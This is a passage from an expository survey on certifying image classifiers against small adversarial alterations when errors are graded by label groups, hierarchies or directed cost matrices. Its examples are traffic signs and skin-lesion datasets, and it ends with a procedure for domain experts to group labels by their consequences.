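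They also tried certifying every pixel at the same coarse level. On Cityscapes and ACDC, this certified more pixels than the adaptive method but scored lower. That comparison is the best evidence for fitting the group to each pixel, if the score measures what matters.

The score depends on how many labels a group contains, not on which labels they are. For example, the network was often uncertain between "building" and "person", which the Cityscapes hierarchy merges as "obstacle". Failing to tell a building from a pedestrian affects the score no more than any other loss of detail in a group of that size.

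*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that certified segmentation still receives less attention than certified classification. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) estimate a range for every label's score at every pixel and call the pixel "unknown" if the leading ranges overlap. These ranges could support the candidate procedure described earlier, with groups in place of exact labels, but the paper reports only exact labels. The method's guarantee is also weaker against an attacker, because it covers a high proportion of randomly drawn alterations and an attacker can look for one it doesn't cover.

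### Retreating to a coarser label without an attacker

A classifier facing ordinary uncertainty can give a coarser label without a robustness certificate. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a brain scan for which a network assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three types of malignant tumor. A system that abstains when its confidence is low would report nothing. Adding the three probabilities gives 99% confidence that the tumor is malignant, which is enough for a doctor to act on.

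The main rule, Climbing, starts with the most probable exact label. If its probability is below a threshold, the program moves up to the next group in the hierarchy and adds up the probabilities of all the labels in that group. It repeats this until the total reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold can never turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because any group further up the same path still contains the true label.

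To set the threshold, Goren and colleagues take a separate set of labeled images. For each image, they find the lowest threshold that would make the answer correct. They then choose a threshold high enough for the desired share of the images. In tests on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers, each calibrated on 5,000 images, the average accuracy error was 0.02 percentage points for targets of 90% and above.

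Raising the accuracy target makes the answers less detailed. The measure of detail uses the same logarithmic formula as certified information gain, except that wrong answers also count. It averaged 0.76 for a target of 95% and 0.40 for a target of 99%. With 1,000 labels, these averages correspond to typical groups of about 5 and 63 labels (as geometric means). The older method used for comparison retained only 0.22 at the 99% target.

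This guarantee doesn't cover adversarial changes. It assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, whereas an attacker chooses an image because the network gets it wrong. If an alteration makes the network assign 0.99 confidence to the label "benign tumor", it also keeps the method from switching to a coarser label, because the confidence is above the threshold. The certificates of Leino and Fredrikson and of Anani and colleagues don't have this weakness because they bound the effect of any permitted alteration.

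Later work has made the answers more flexible but mostly kept the same assumption. It uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the true one for a chosen share of new images. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the set to one group in the hierarchy, or relaxes this restriction to get smaller sets. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) mixes exact labels and groups in one answer. On ImageNet, with a target of 98%, its answers had 3.7 entries on average, compared with 11.0 for a plain list of labels. But those 3.7 entries covered 86 labels, so the shorter answers were much vaguer. The researchers judged a sample of ImageNet answers themselves and preferred the mixed ones 71% of the time, which is weak evidence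 about other users.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) does cover attacks. The method uses a Lipschitz bound to limit how far an alteration can move each label's score, then enlarges the set to include every label that could be in the set for the unaltered image. The enlarged set contains the true label for at least the chosen share of images, even if an attacker alters each one within the permitted distance. Unlike Leino and Fredrikson's certificate, this guarantee is about the true label, but it holds only on average over images.

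On ImageNet, with a Euclidean distance of 0.02 and a target of 90%, the sets averaged 111 labels and contained the true label 97.4% of the time. The best earlier method that Massena and colleagues could run at this scale returned all 1,000 labels. Their sets are built without a hierarchy, so a set of 111 labels might contain only dog breeds or include both dogs and buses.

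## What if one mistake is worse than its reverse?

Grouping labels treats two labels as interchangeable, even though mistaking one for the other can be much more dangerous than the reverse. A car that mistakes a yield sign for a stop sign stops unnecessarily, but a car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign may drive into crossing traffic. To distinguish these errors, an analyst has to specify which wrong answers are acceptable for each true label.

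### What groups can express

Tolerating a mistake but not its reverse requires a relation directed from the true label to the predicted one. Groups cannot express this if a mistake is tolerable exactly when some accepted group contains both labels, because the order of the labels then doesn't matter. This is true whether the groups overlap or form a partition. In a partition, tolerance is also transitive, so if a may be mistaken for b and b for c, then a may be mistaken for c. Overlapping groups don't require this. For example, they can allow cat to be mistaken for horse and horse for car, but not cat for car.

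The table is an invented example of such a relation for four signs.

| True sign | Read as stop | Read as yield | Read as limit 30 | Read as limit 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | correct | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Yield | tolerable | correct | unsafe | unsafe |
| Limit 30 | unsafe | unsafe | correct | unsafe |
| Limit 80 | unsafe | unsafe | tolerable | correct |

The only partition that accepts no unsafe errors in this table puts each sign in its own group. A larger group would accept mistaking any of its signs for another, and for every pair of signs here, at least one direction is unsafe. Single-sign groups amount to ordinary local robustness, which also rejects the two tolerable errors.

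A list of accepted groups can still reproduce the table if the verdict starts from the true label. Take the list

∅, {stop}, {stop, yield}, {30}, {30, 80}, L,

and require every prediction to lie in cl({y}), the smallest group around the true label y. For a yield sign this group is {stop, yield}, but for a stop sign it is only {stop}. In the CIFAR-10 hierarchy the same rule produced an accidental asymmetry between cat and horse, whereas here the analyst intends it. Coherence alone would not work, because {stop, yield} is on the list and a stop sign read as yield would pass.

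This rule still forces transitivity, so if cl({80}) contains 50 and cl({50}) contains 30, then cl({80}) must contain 30. An analyst who tolerates a small drop in speed but not sudden braking from 80 to 30 needs a table without this constraint.

### Acting on the strictest label

Grouping stop and yield signs is defensible if the vehicle treats every sign in the group as the strictest one. A car that halts at both signs also halts at a stop sign that the network misreads as yield, so this dangerous error does no harm. Marzari and colleagues suggest a fallback of this kind, in which the robot slows down and stops even if the sign is really a yield sign.

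The drawback is needless stops, possibly many of them. When the network answers "yield", the sign could be a real yield sign or a misclassified stop sign, so the car has to stop at every sign the network labels "yield", including those it has classified correctly. A fast certificate like Leino and Fredrikson's could prevent some of these stops by showing that no small alteration to the picture would change the network's label to "stop". That helps only if the network classifies unaltered stop signs correctly.

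Needless stops can also be dangerous. In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) assigned costs in thousands of euros to misreadings of ten German signs, based on estimated fines and vehicle damage. They assigned a higher cost to reading a speed limit as a stop sign than as a construction sign. They also consider it more dangerous to read a 30 mph limit as a stop sign than as a 15 mph limit.

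For speed limits, acting on the strictest label is harder to defend, since the car would drive at 30 on a road where everyone else drives at 80. The invented table may be too lenient here. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) rates the possible misreadings of German signs from 0 (no safety risk) to 2 (possible serious accident). It gives a 2 both to reading a limit of 60 as 120 and to reading 120 as 60. Its worksheet lists abrupt braking among the effects of a misread sign.

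Some groups have no strictest member. A sign that allows driving straight on or turning right is neither stricter nor looser than one that allows straight on or left, and Gao and colleagues rate both directions of that confusion 2. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, found the same difficulty in traffic law. They sorted the objects in the German road regulations into 39 categories, each with its own set of duties for the driver, and looked for cases where a car could safely assume the more demanding category. They found only four candidates and rejected two, because a car that guessed wrongly about a motorway or a built-up area would badly misjudge the permitted speed. Their analysis suggests that a safe strictest label is uncommon, but it leaves out the different kinds of traffic sign, so it isn't evidence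 against halting at yield signs.

A car can also weigh needless stops against missed ones. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a stop sign and 1 for a needless stop. If the sign is a yield sign with probability 0.95 and a stop sign with probability 0.05, treating it as yield has an average penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and treating it as stop has an average penalty of 0.95. The car should keep going. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the average penalties are 4 and 0.6, so it should stop. Liu and colleagues use a more cautious rule, which averages only over the worst outcomes. If it averages over the worst 10% of cases, the car should stop in the first example too. Treating the sign as yield then has an average penalty of 5, because half of those cases are missed stop signs, and treating it as stop has an average penalty of 1. The probabilities come from the network's own output on several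 noisy camera frames, so an attacker who distorts that output also distorts the decision.

### Putting the direction into the certificate

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) accounts for the direction of the error in the proof. It starts from a cost matrix C, whose entry C_yk is the harm done when an attacker makes the network classify an image with true label y as k. In the simplest version, every entry is 0 or 1. The set Ω_y contains the harmful targets for y, which are all k with C_yk > 0. In the four-sign example, the harmful targets are the two speed limits for yield and all three other signs for stop.

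An image passes if its true label provably holds its own against each harmful label:

J(x; y, k) ≥ 0 for every k in Ω_y.

Here J(x; y, k) is a lower bound on f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) over the whole perturbation set. It comes from Wong and Kolter's earlier method, which replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities that bound its output, so J takes little computation. Because the test uses the true label as its reference, a classifier fails if it gives the same harmful answer throughout the perturbation set.

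The test is stricter than the matrix requires. In the earlier example with scores 1 + x for stop, 1 − x for yield and 0.5 for speed limit, suppose the true sign is yield. Yield scores below speed limit when x exceeds 0.5, so the certificate fails. But stop has the highest score there, and reading yield as stop is tolerable. The matrix requires only that the classifier never predicts a label in Ω_y on the perturbation set. This is a group property, with the tolerable labels for y (including y) as the group. A verifier can therefore check any matrix of zeros and ones with one group query per image, and only the choice of group depends on the true label.

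A partition is the special case in which C_yk is 0 if y and k share a group and 1 otherwise. With the groups {stop, yield} and {30, 80}, C_yk is 0 for four of the twelve possible errors and 1 for the other eight, whereas the four-sign table has only two zeros.

A cost matrix can also represent a hierarchy of nested partitions, if C_yk is the finest level at which one group contains both y and k. The graded verdict is then the largest C_yk over all labels k that the network can predict. The same formula gives a graded verdict for any other cost matrix, which is the worst harm an alteration can cause. When costs vary, Zhang and Evans instead add up the costs of all the harmful labels that the bounds fail to rule out, although the network gives only one answer for each altered image.

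### Training for the errors that matter

Their training method minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the usual classification loss, averaged over the training images. The second penalizes weak certificates:

α · Σ_y (1/N_y) Σ_{images with label y} log(1 + Σ_{k in Ω_y} C_yk · exp(−J(x; y, k))).

N_y is the number of training images with label y, and α sets how much robustness counts relative to accuracy. Labels with no harmful targets add nothing. If a label has one harmful target, with cost 1, an image with bound J = 3 adds about 0.05 to the inner sum, and an image with J = −3 adds about 3.05. Training therefore concentrates on images where a harmful error is still possible.

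The table shows the share of test images that lack a certificate against the chosen errors. Ordinary robust training treats all errors as equally bad. Pixel values could change by up to 0.2 of the full range in digit images and up to two brightness steps in photographs.

| Dataset | Harmful errors | Ordinary robust training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
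| MNIST | any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST | any misreading of an even digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | animal read as vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | vehicle read as animal | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The gains are largest when few errors count as harmful, because the network can then ignore the other errors. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed for digits and improved for photographs.

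The last two rows cover animals and vehicles, which together make up all 10,000 test photographs. The network with ordinary robust training is the same in both rows, so its results can be combined. About 14.8% of the photographs lack a certificate. For the other 85.2%, no permitted change can make the network mistake an animal for a vehicle or the reverse. This amounts to a graded verdict at the coarsest level on 200 times as many photographs as Marzari and colleagues tested, with horses counted only as animals. The results for the two cost-sensitive networks can't be combined because each network was trained for one direction.

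Costs can also vary with the size of the mistake. Zhang and Evans imagine a check forger who wants to make amounts look larger. They set the cost of reading digit i as a larger digit j to (j − i)², so reading a 1 as a 7 has a cost of 36 and reading a 7 as a 1 has a cost of 0. Training with these costs reduced the average cost per image from 2.245 to 0.947.

With only two labels, a network can be designed to guard against mistakes in one direction. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, consider attackers who want spam to pass as ordinary mail and never the reverse. They use a network whose score is a convex function of suitably transformed inputs. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so the score and slope at one input limit how far the score can drop as the input changes. A simple formula then gives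 a distance within which the label is certified not to change, but only for the sensitive label, here spam.

### A version for larger networks

The convex relaxation behind Zhang and Evans's method is too slow for large networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced it with randomized smoothing, the voting method that Anani and colleagues use for street scenes. If the winning label gets a share p of the noisy copies and the most frequent harmful label gets a share q, no alteration smaller than

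(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

can produce a harmful answer, with σ and Φ defined as before. The standard certificate uses the same formula with q as the share of the runner-up, whether or not the runner-up is harmful.

Suppose a yield sign gets 60% of the votes for yield, 35% for stop, 4% for limit 30 and 1% for limit 80, with σ = 0.5. The standard certified distance is 0.16, with q equal to stop's 35%. If reading yield as stop is tolerable, q falls to 4% and the distance rises to 0.50. Because the program can run only a finite number of noisy copies, it uses a cautious low estimate of p and a cautious high estimate of q. It also computes the standard distance and reports the larger of the two. An image that the smoothed network misreads before any alteration gets a distance of zero, even if the error is tolerable, so this test too is stricter than the matrix requires.

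Xin and colleagues trained networks to enlarge these distances, with extra weight on costly errors. Their CIFAR-10 tests used a Euclidean distance of 0.5. When any misclassification of a cat counted as harmful, they certified 54.8% of cats, compared with 27.3% for the best method that treats all errors alike. Most of this gain came from giving cats more weight, since an existing method with that one change reached 53.5%. When only mistaking a cat for a dog counted as harmful, the new method certified 92.4%, compared with 80.4% for the existing method with more weight on cats and 58.0% for the best method that treats all errors alike.

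At half that distance, they also compared their method with Zhang and Evans's on one kind of error. The certified shares were close, at 93.5% and 92.4%, but the new method classified 80.9% of all photographs correctly, compared with 61.2% for the old one. However, the new certificates are statistical and apply to the smoothed network, whereas Zhang and Evans's are ordinary proofs.

Reducing one mistake can make its reverse much more common. After a network was trained to protect cats, its error rate on unaltered cat photographs fell from 40.1% to 11.1%, but the share of dogs it misclassified as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Counting all errors, it misclassified 53.5% of dogs, up from 31.0%. Part of the protection therefore came from answering "cat" more readily. Training did not discourage this because the matrix assigned no penalty to misclassifying a dog. Overall accuracy stayed at about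 67%, so it did not reveal the change.

The most realistic test used photographs of skin lesions, with a penalty of 10 for calling a malignant lesion benign and 1 for the reverse. (The paper's appendix lists dermatofibroma, a benign growth, as malignant, apparently a misprint for melanoma.) The share of sensitive images with a certificate rose from 21.1% with the best ordinary method to 34.4%. The network also recognized 41.3% of malignant lesions, up from 25.0%. It still missed more than half of them even without an attacker, so a tenfold penalty in training does not ensure that the more serious error is rare.

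### Filling in the matrix

A cost matrix for n labels has n(n − 1) entries, one for each possible error, while a partition takes one decision per label. The matrix has 12 entries for four signs, 90 for the ten CIFAR-10 labels, and 1,806 for the 43 German road signs. It would have 999,000 for the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Xin and colleagues note that the time their certification takes also grows with the square of the number of labels in the worst case. They expect this to matter little in practice, because usually only a few errors are serious and the rest can be set to zero. But someone still has to judge which errors those are, as the dog example shows.

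Gao and colleagues did rate every possible error for the German signs, and their ratings show that networks with similar accuracy can make very different numbers of severe errors. Under one attack, a network called VGG16 classified 56.8% of signs correctly and EfficientNetB0 classified 55.5% correctly, but VGG16 made 195 errors of the worst kind and EfficientNetB0 made 118.

Much of that detail concerns how severe a mistake is, not its direction. In the published five-sign extract, eight of the ten pairs have the same rating both ways. The exceptions are "go right" paired with each of the two speed limits. Reading the speed limit as "go right" is rated 1, and the reverse is rated 0. A symmetric matrix, with half as many entries, would have captured nearly all of this extract.

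Large matrices are also hard to check. The same extract assigns 0 (no safety risk) to reading a stop sign as a general danger warning, although a car that obeyed the warning might not stop. A reviewer could easily overlook this entry in a list of 1,806 ratings. The problem is easier to spot in a partition, where the stop sign and the danger sign would appear in the same group.

Ranking labels within groups takes fewer decisions than filling in a full matrix. The analyst sorts the labels into groups, ranks the members of each group by strictness where a ranking makes sense, and tolerates only errors toward the stricter label. Four group assignments and two rankings reproduce the four-sign table. Labels with no natural order, such as the two turning signs, stay in separate groups. The analyst fills in individual entries only for errors that the rankings get wrong.

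## On what grounds should labels be grouped?

A graded verdict counts every confusion within a group as acceptable, so its meaning depends on why the analyst grouped those labels. Analysts commonly group labels because their images look alike, an existing taxonomy places them close together, the network tends to confuse them, or people act on them in the same way.

With skin lesions, these grounds can lead to very different groups. A melanoma, an aggressive cancer, can look much like a harmless mole, but a doctor should treat the melanoma early and can leave the mole alone. Two kinds of ordinary mole may look different even though neither needs treatment. For a safety verdict, the consequences should decide whether a confusion is acceptable. The other three grounds are useful for drafting the groups and finding pairs of labels that need careful judgment.

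### Labels that look alike

The best argument for grouping labels by visual likeness is that some photographs don't contain enough information to separate two labels. An error may then reflect the photograph rather than a fault in the network, as with the ambiguous digits that Afzal and colleagues studied. Likeness can also be measured. When a model names the wrong color for part of a bird, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores the answer with a standard formula for how different two colors appear, so for a brown wing "red" gets more credit than "green".

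But grouping labels by appearance would excuse errors between labels that look alike, and these can be the most dangerous ones. Yilmaz, Yasar and colleagues (2024) describe many such pairs in *DERM12345*, a dataset of 12,345 magnified photographs of skin lesions from Turkey, with 40 labels. Congenital moles, which are present at birth, and Spitz/Reed moles are both easy to mistake for melanoma. The researchers included benign lesions that resemble cancers because a useful classifier has to tell them apart.

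The dataset's own labels already group some moles by appearance. Yilmaz and colleagues divide most moles into banal (ordinary) and dysplastic (irregular) ones, and then by their depth in the skin. But they group dysplastic moles in the deeper layer, the dermis, with banal dermal moles because the two have similar patterns. They also report that doctors routinely follow up dysplastic moles rather than banal ones. A classifier trained on these labels can't identify which dermal moles are dysplastic, and no verifier can detect the omission, because the labels don't record the distinction.

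### Labels that a taxonomy puts together

A published taxonomy has the advantage that its makers didn't design it to make a particular network look good. It may also cover thousands of labels, too many to sort by hand. WordNet is the usual choice for everyday objects. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) describes earlier work that used WordNet to measure how severe a classifier's mistakes are.

WordNet is a doubtful guide even to meaning. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) points out that it lists the indigo bunting under finches, although the bird belongs to the cardinal family. WordNet also places "tusker" directly under "mammal". "Tusker" and "African elephant" are both among the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so one photograph can fit both, even though they are far apart in WordNet. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) reports that only 350 of the 1,000 labels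 have narrower categories beneath them in WordNet. The labels therefore differ widely in how specific they are.

Biological taxonomies are more carefully maintained, but biologists still revise them. Rayeed and colleagues test models on the names of organisms at eight ranks, from phylum down to common name. For reptiles they use only seven, because a major biodiversity database reclassified lizards and snakes from an order to a class in 2022 and left the order blank. Such a revision could change a graded verdict without any change in the network or the animals. Close relatives can also differ in ways that matter for safety. The mushroom genus *Amanita* includes both the deadly death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom, so a foraging app that treated the genus as one group could lead someone to eat a death cap.

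The DERM12345 taxonomy suits its purpose better, since dermatologists built it for diagnosis. They grouped lesions first by whether the lesion arises from pigment cells (melanocytic) or not, and then by whether it is benign, malignant or indeterminate. The resulting five superclasses contain 15 main classes and 40 labels. No superclass mixes benign and malignant lesions. But the taxonomy also separates lesions by cell type, which may not affect what a doctor does. Some placements are also conventions. Yilmaz and colleagues deliberately classify solar lentigo, a harmless spot on sun-exposed skin, as melanocytic, although it is not primarily a pigment-cell lesion.

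### Distance in a taxonomy

A taxonomy can also grade errors by distance, without fixed groups. Sha, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Hierarchical Knowledge Loss for Fault Intensity Diagnosis*, count the steps from each of two labels up to their nearest common group and add them. Rayeed and colleagues use a related measure, Wu–Palmer similarity:

similarity(a, b) = 2 · depth(c) / [depth(a) + depth(b)],

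where c is the deepest group containing both a and b, and depth is the number of steps from the top of the tree. If a model misidentifies a warbler, "thrush family" therefore scores higher than "fungi", though both are wrong.

The table applies both measures to DERM12345, with the main classes split into two levels so that every label is four steps from the top. The last column gives a likely result of each error, based on how Yilmaz and colleagues describe the lesions. A compound mole is partly flat and partly raised, and a Miescher mole is a usually benign kind found on the face.

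| True lesion | Predicted lesion | Deepest shared group | Distance | Similarity | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miescher mole | common compound mole | banal compound moles | 2 | 0.75 | little or none |
| Congenital compound mole | common compound mole | banal compound moles | 2 | 0.75 | nobody records a raised cancer risk |
| Dysplastic junctional mole | banal junctional mole | benign melanocytic lesions | 6 | 0.25 | the mole may go unmonitored |
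| Solar lentigo | seborrheic keratosis | only the whole tree | 8 | 0 | little, since both are benign |
| Melanoma | basal cell carcinoma | only the whole tree | 8 | 0 | doctors treat a cancer, perhaps too slowly |
| Melanoma | common compound mole | only the whole tree | 8 | 0 | a cancer may go untreated |

The last three errors have the same distance but very different consequences. Mistaking a solar lentigo for a seborrheic keratosis gets the worst possible score, although it is an especially mild error because the lentigo can develop into the keratosis. Both measures are also symmetric, as any tree distance is, so mistaking a mole for a melanoma counts the same as the reverse. A cost matrix can score these two errors differently.

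Genetic distance can also conflict with appearance. In *How wrong is wrong?*, Manning, Pless and Szajnfarber trained two networks to recognize 120 dog breeds and graded each error by the genetic distance between the breeds. The network with 89.4% accuracy made closer errors, averaging 0.390 on a normalized scale, than the one with 76.1% accuracy, which averaged 0.431. But some breeds that look alike are only distantly related, so the method grades an understandable confusion between them as severe. Training a network to avoid genetically distant errors barely changed the average distance (from 0.3067 to 0.3057, on a different scale) and reduced accuracy by 3%.

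Some labels have no natural taxonomy. Manning and colleagues ask how far a pistol is from a smartphone, and suggest that people could construct an artificial graph where no natural one exists. But to construct one for a safety verdict, people would have to judge how harmful each confusion is, which the taxonomy was supposed to tell them.

### Testing a classifier on the skin taxonomy

Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H2EDL*, motivate their classifier by noting that calling a melanoma benign is worse than confusing two subtypes of mole. Ordinary accuracy counts these errors equally. Their classifier instead follows the taxonomy from the top, with a small predictor at each branching point. Each predictor outputs a probability and an amount of evidence for each branch.

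Suppose a predictor has to choose between two branches and finds evidence of 6 for one and 2 for the other. In the standard version, it adds 1 to each, which gives probabilities of 7/10 and 3/10. Its uncertainty is the share of the total that came from the added amounts, here 2/10. If the evidence were 0.6 and 0.2, the uncertainty would rise to 2/2.8, or 71%. The classifier multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability of each label. It can therefore report strong evidence that a lesion is benign but little evidence about which kind of mole it is.

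Liu and Zhuang measure severity using only the photographs that the classifier labels wrongly. They record the depth of the first wrong branch, counting the choice of superclass as 0, and the share of errors that stay within the correct group at a chosen level. For example, a classifier that mistakes a dysplastic junctional mole for a banal junctional one chooses the right superclass but the wrong main class, so the first wrong branch is at depth 1.

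On DERM12345, 30.0% of the errors kept the correct class at the second level (such as banal, dysplastic or melanoma), and the mean depth of the first wrong branch was 1.277. Liu and Zhuang also tested on photographs of aircraft, where 46.2% of errors kept the correct manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary classifier. The 19% improvement in their abstract comes from this aircraft test, and they report a smaller improvement for skin lesions.

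The table shows balanced accuracy on the skin photographs. This is the average of the accuracies for each class, so rare lesions count as much as common ones.

| Level | Ordinary classifier | Liu and Zhuang's basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Superclass | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| Second level | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| Third level | 45.1% | 48.1% |
| Exact label | 32.9% | 32.1% |

Liu and Zhuang seem to attribute 70–74% of the errors to the choice of superclass, which is inconsistent with their other figures. If 70% of errors began at depth 0, the mean depth could be at most 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, but the reported mean is 1.277. Given that mean and the 30.0%, at most about 32% of errors began with the superclass and at least 38% at the second level.

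About four in five of the dataset's photographs show benign melanocytic lesions, nearly all of them banal or dysplastic moles. Many of the second-level errors are therefore probably confusions between moles that doctors monitor and moles that they don't. Grouping by superclass would count these errors as acceptable, because both kinds of mole belong to the same superclass. The test used unaltered photographs, so its results guarantee nothing about slightly altered ones.

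### Labels that the network confuses

A network's own errors are the easiest basis for grouping labels, because an analyst can read them from test results without asking an expert. The resulting groups can also be sensible. On CIFAR-100, for example, most of the sets that Leino and Fredrikson's network formed contained labels from only one superclass.

Grouping labels because the classifier confuses them is circular when the groups are used for a safety verdict. Suppose a classifier often mistakes melanomas for moles. Merging the two labels for that reason would stop these errors from counting as unsafe, and the worse the classifier is at detecting cancer, the stronger the case for merging would be. This could easily happen in practice. The network that Xin and colleagues trained with a tenfold penalty for missing malignant lesions still missed more than half of them.

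Groups of this kind also make networks hard to compare, since each network is judged by its own groups. The observed confusions also depend on how they are sought, as Ma and colleagues showed with targeted attacks. Liu and Zhuang object similarly to an earlier method that derives groups from the network's own weights, because the resulting sets of labels may be arbitrary, with no principle for deciding which are meaningful.

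A classifier's confusions are still useful for deciding which pairs of labels experts should judge first. If it often labels melanomas as congenital moles, experts should start with that pair, but the frequency of the error is not a reason to accept it.

### Labels that lead to the same action

Grouping by consequences starts from what people or machines do with the answer, as in the stop and yield group. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that such a hierarchy reflects the analyst's perspective, but argue that the field accepts this subjectivity because it usually rests on domain knowledge.

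Sha and colleagues used domain knowledge to build label trees by hand for recognizing cavitation, the formation and collapse of bubbles in a liquid, from the sound of industrial valves. One tree divides the sounds into cavitation and non-cavitation, and then divides cavitation into incipient, constant and choked-flow. They consider this approach most accurate when there are a moderate number of labels and a clear structure. However, it is subjective and expensive, and it doesn't extend easily to large sets of labels or to other fields. A fixed tree may also become outdated as the faults in a machine change.

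They add that the right tree for one dataset may depend on the task. In their second example, damage to bearings, the tree first separates damage to the inner ring from damage to the outer ring, and then grades its severity. This tree would suit a technician who needs to know which part is damaged. A manager deciding how soon to stop the machine would do better with a tree that first separates mild damage from severe damage, whichever ring it affects. Neither tree is more correct in general, so anyone giving a graded verdict should state which decision its groups are meant for.

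Grouping labels by their consequences works poorly when the analyst overlooks some of them. Suppose a clinic uses a classifier only to decide whether to take a biopsy today. A congenital mole and a common mole might both need no biopsy, so the analyst merges the two labels. That grouping works for the biopsy decision, but if the merged label then goes into the patient's record, a later doctor may not learn that the mole is congenital and carries a raised risk of melanoma.

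Groups based on consequences may contain labels that have nothing else in common. A red birthmark and a brown, wart-like growth can share a group because both are harmless. If tiny changes to a photograph make a network switch between them, the switch doesn't harm the patient, but the network may be relying on features that will fail elsewhere. Engineers improving the network would want to know about the switch, so it makes sense to report the exact-label result too.

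### Can software propose the groups?

Marzari and colleagues suggest learning hierarchies from data in future work to reduce manual effort, and adapting them to the context in which a system operates. Language models could draft these hierarchies, because they can sort hundreds of labels in seconds and explain each choice. The available evidence gives reasons for caution, though it mostly concerns other kinds of taxonomy.

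*TaxoBench* (2026) analyzes 1,000 taxonomies that language models generated to organize research papers. The errors included overlapping categories at the same level, categories based on inconsistent criteria, and broad concepts filed under narrow ones. Some taxonomies left out important fields or added irrelevant ones. Several of these errors would affect a graded verdict. If "malignant" and "on the face" were categories at the same level, a melanoma on the face would belong to both, and mistaking it for a harmless mole on the face would count as acceptable because both are in the second category.

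*AutoEmpirical* (2025) uses language models to classify software faults, but gives them a complete taxonomy from earlier research, with five main causes of faults and 17 subcategories, instead of asking them to invent one. Its stated reason is that a model's own categories and names may differ from those of human experts, even if the model has captured the underlying structure.

*The LLM Bottleneck* divides the work of checking image labels in a more promising way. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, searched the WordNet hierarchy for errors, and the researchers then checked its findings against reliable taxonomies in Wikipedia. They caught the misplaced indigo bunting this way. A similar check could help with safety groups, since a model might flag a proposed group that contains both a benign lesion and its malignant counterpart. But whether a clinic can tolerate a particular error depends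 on what that clinic does next, so it can't be looked up in a reference work the way a bird's family can.

None of these three works tests whether a generated hierarchy groups labels by harm. For now, a language model's draft, like an existing taxonomy, is best treated as a list of suggestions for experts to check.

### A procedure for domain experts

The following procedure makes consequences the deciding ground and uses the others to save effort.

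1. List every action that depends on the label, including later ones such as follow-up appointments and entries in a patient's record.
2. For each true label and each wrong answer, decide whether the resulting change in those actions is tolerable. Judge the two directions separately, and start with the pairs that look alike or that the network often confuses.
3. Put two labels in the same group only if both directions are tolerable.
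4. Before accepting a group of three or more labels, check every pair in it.

Take six labels from DERM12345 and suppose that a clinic acts on them as follows. It does nothing about Miescher moles and common compound moles, checks congenital and dysplastic moles every year, removes basal cell carcinomas within a few weeks, and removes melanomas at once. (These actions are invented, and dermatologists would have to supply the real ones.)

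Mistaking a dysplastic mole for a common one means the patient misses the yearly checks, which the clinic considers unsafe. The reverse error leads to an unnecessary appointment, which the clinic can tolerate. Because only one of these errors is tolerable, the two labels belong in separate groups. Melanoma and basal cell carcinoma also belong in separate groups, because mistaking the first for the second delays urgent surgery. The result is four groups: {Miescher, common compound}, {congenital, dysplastic}, {basal cell carcinoma} and {melanoma}.

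The clinic's groups differ from the taxonomy. They separate banal congenital compound moles from common compound moles, which the taxonomy places side by side, and they join congenital moles with dysplastic ones, which may share only a superclass there.

Experts can build a coarser level by repeating the procedure with a weaker standard. For example, they might require only that everyone with cancer has surgery and nobody without cancer has surgery for it. The four kinds of mole then form one group and the two cancers form another. Only five pairs of labels need a new judgment, because the two pairs that already share a group lead to the same action and so also meet the weaker standard. Merging whole groups also keeps the two levels nested, as a graded verdict requires.

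The pair-by-pair check matters when experts tolerate small differences between actions. Suppose engineers can accept confusing incipient with constant cavitation, and constant with choked-flow cavitation, in either direction. They may still be unable to accept mistaking choked-flow for incipient cavitation, since they might leave a valve running that needs immediate attention. Sha and colleagues' tree doesn't show this difference because all three labels are the same distance apart in it. The engineers can use two overlapping groups that share "constant", or group only one of the two pairs and leave the third label on its own.

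A group of g labels contains g(g − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of five needs ten checks, each in both directions. The full list of 40 skin lesions has 780 pairs, or 1,560 directed errors, which is a lot for dermatologists to review. They can reduce the work by first assigning actions to each label. Labels with the same actions can share a group without further checks, because if a and b lead to the same actions, and b and c do too, then so do a and c. The dermatologists then need to compare labels with different actions only if they want to group them anyway.

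Checking pairs of labels is enough when the system acts on one photograph at a time, because each action then depends on a single label. A car that acts on a series of video frames needs a further check, because labels alternating between 30 and 50 mph could make it brake and accelerate repeatedly, even if each label is acceptable on its own.

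## How can expert tuning of the groups mislead, and what guards against it?

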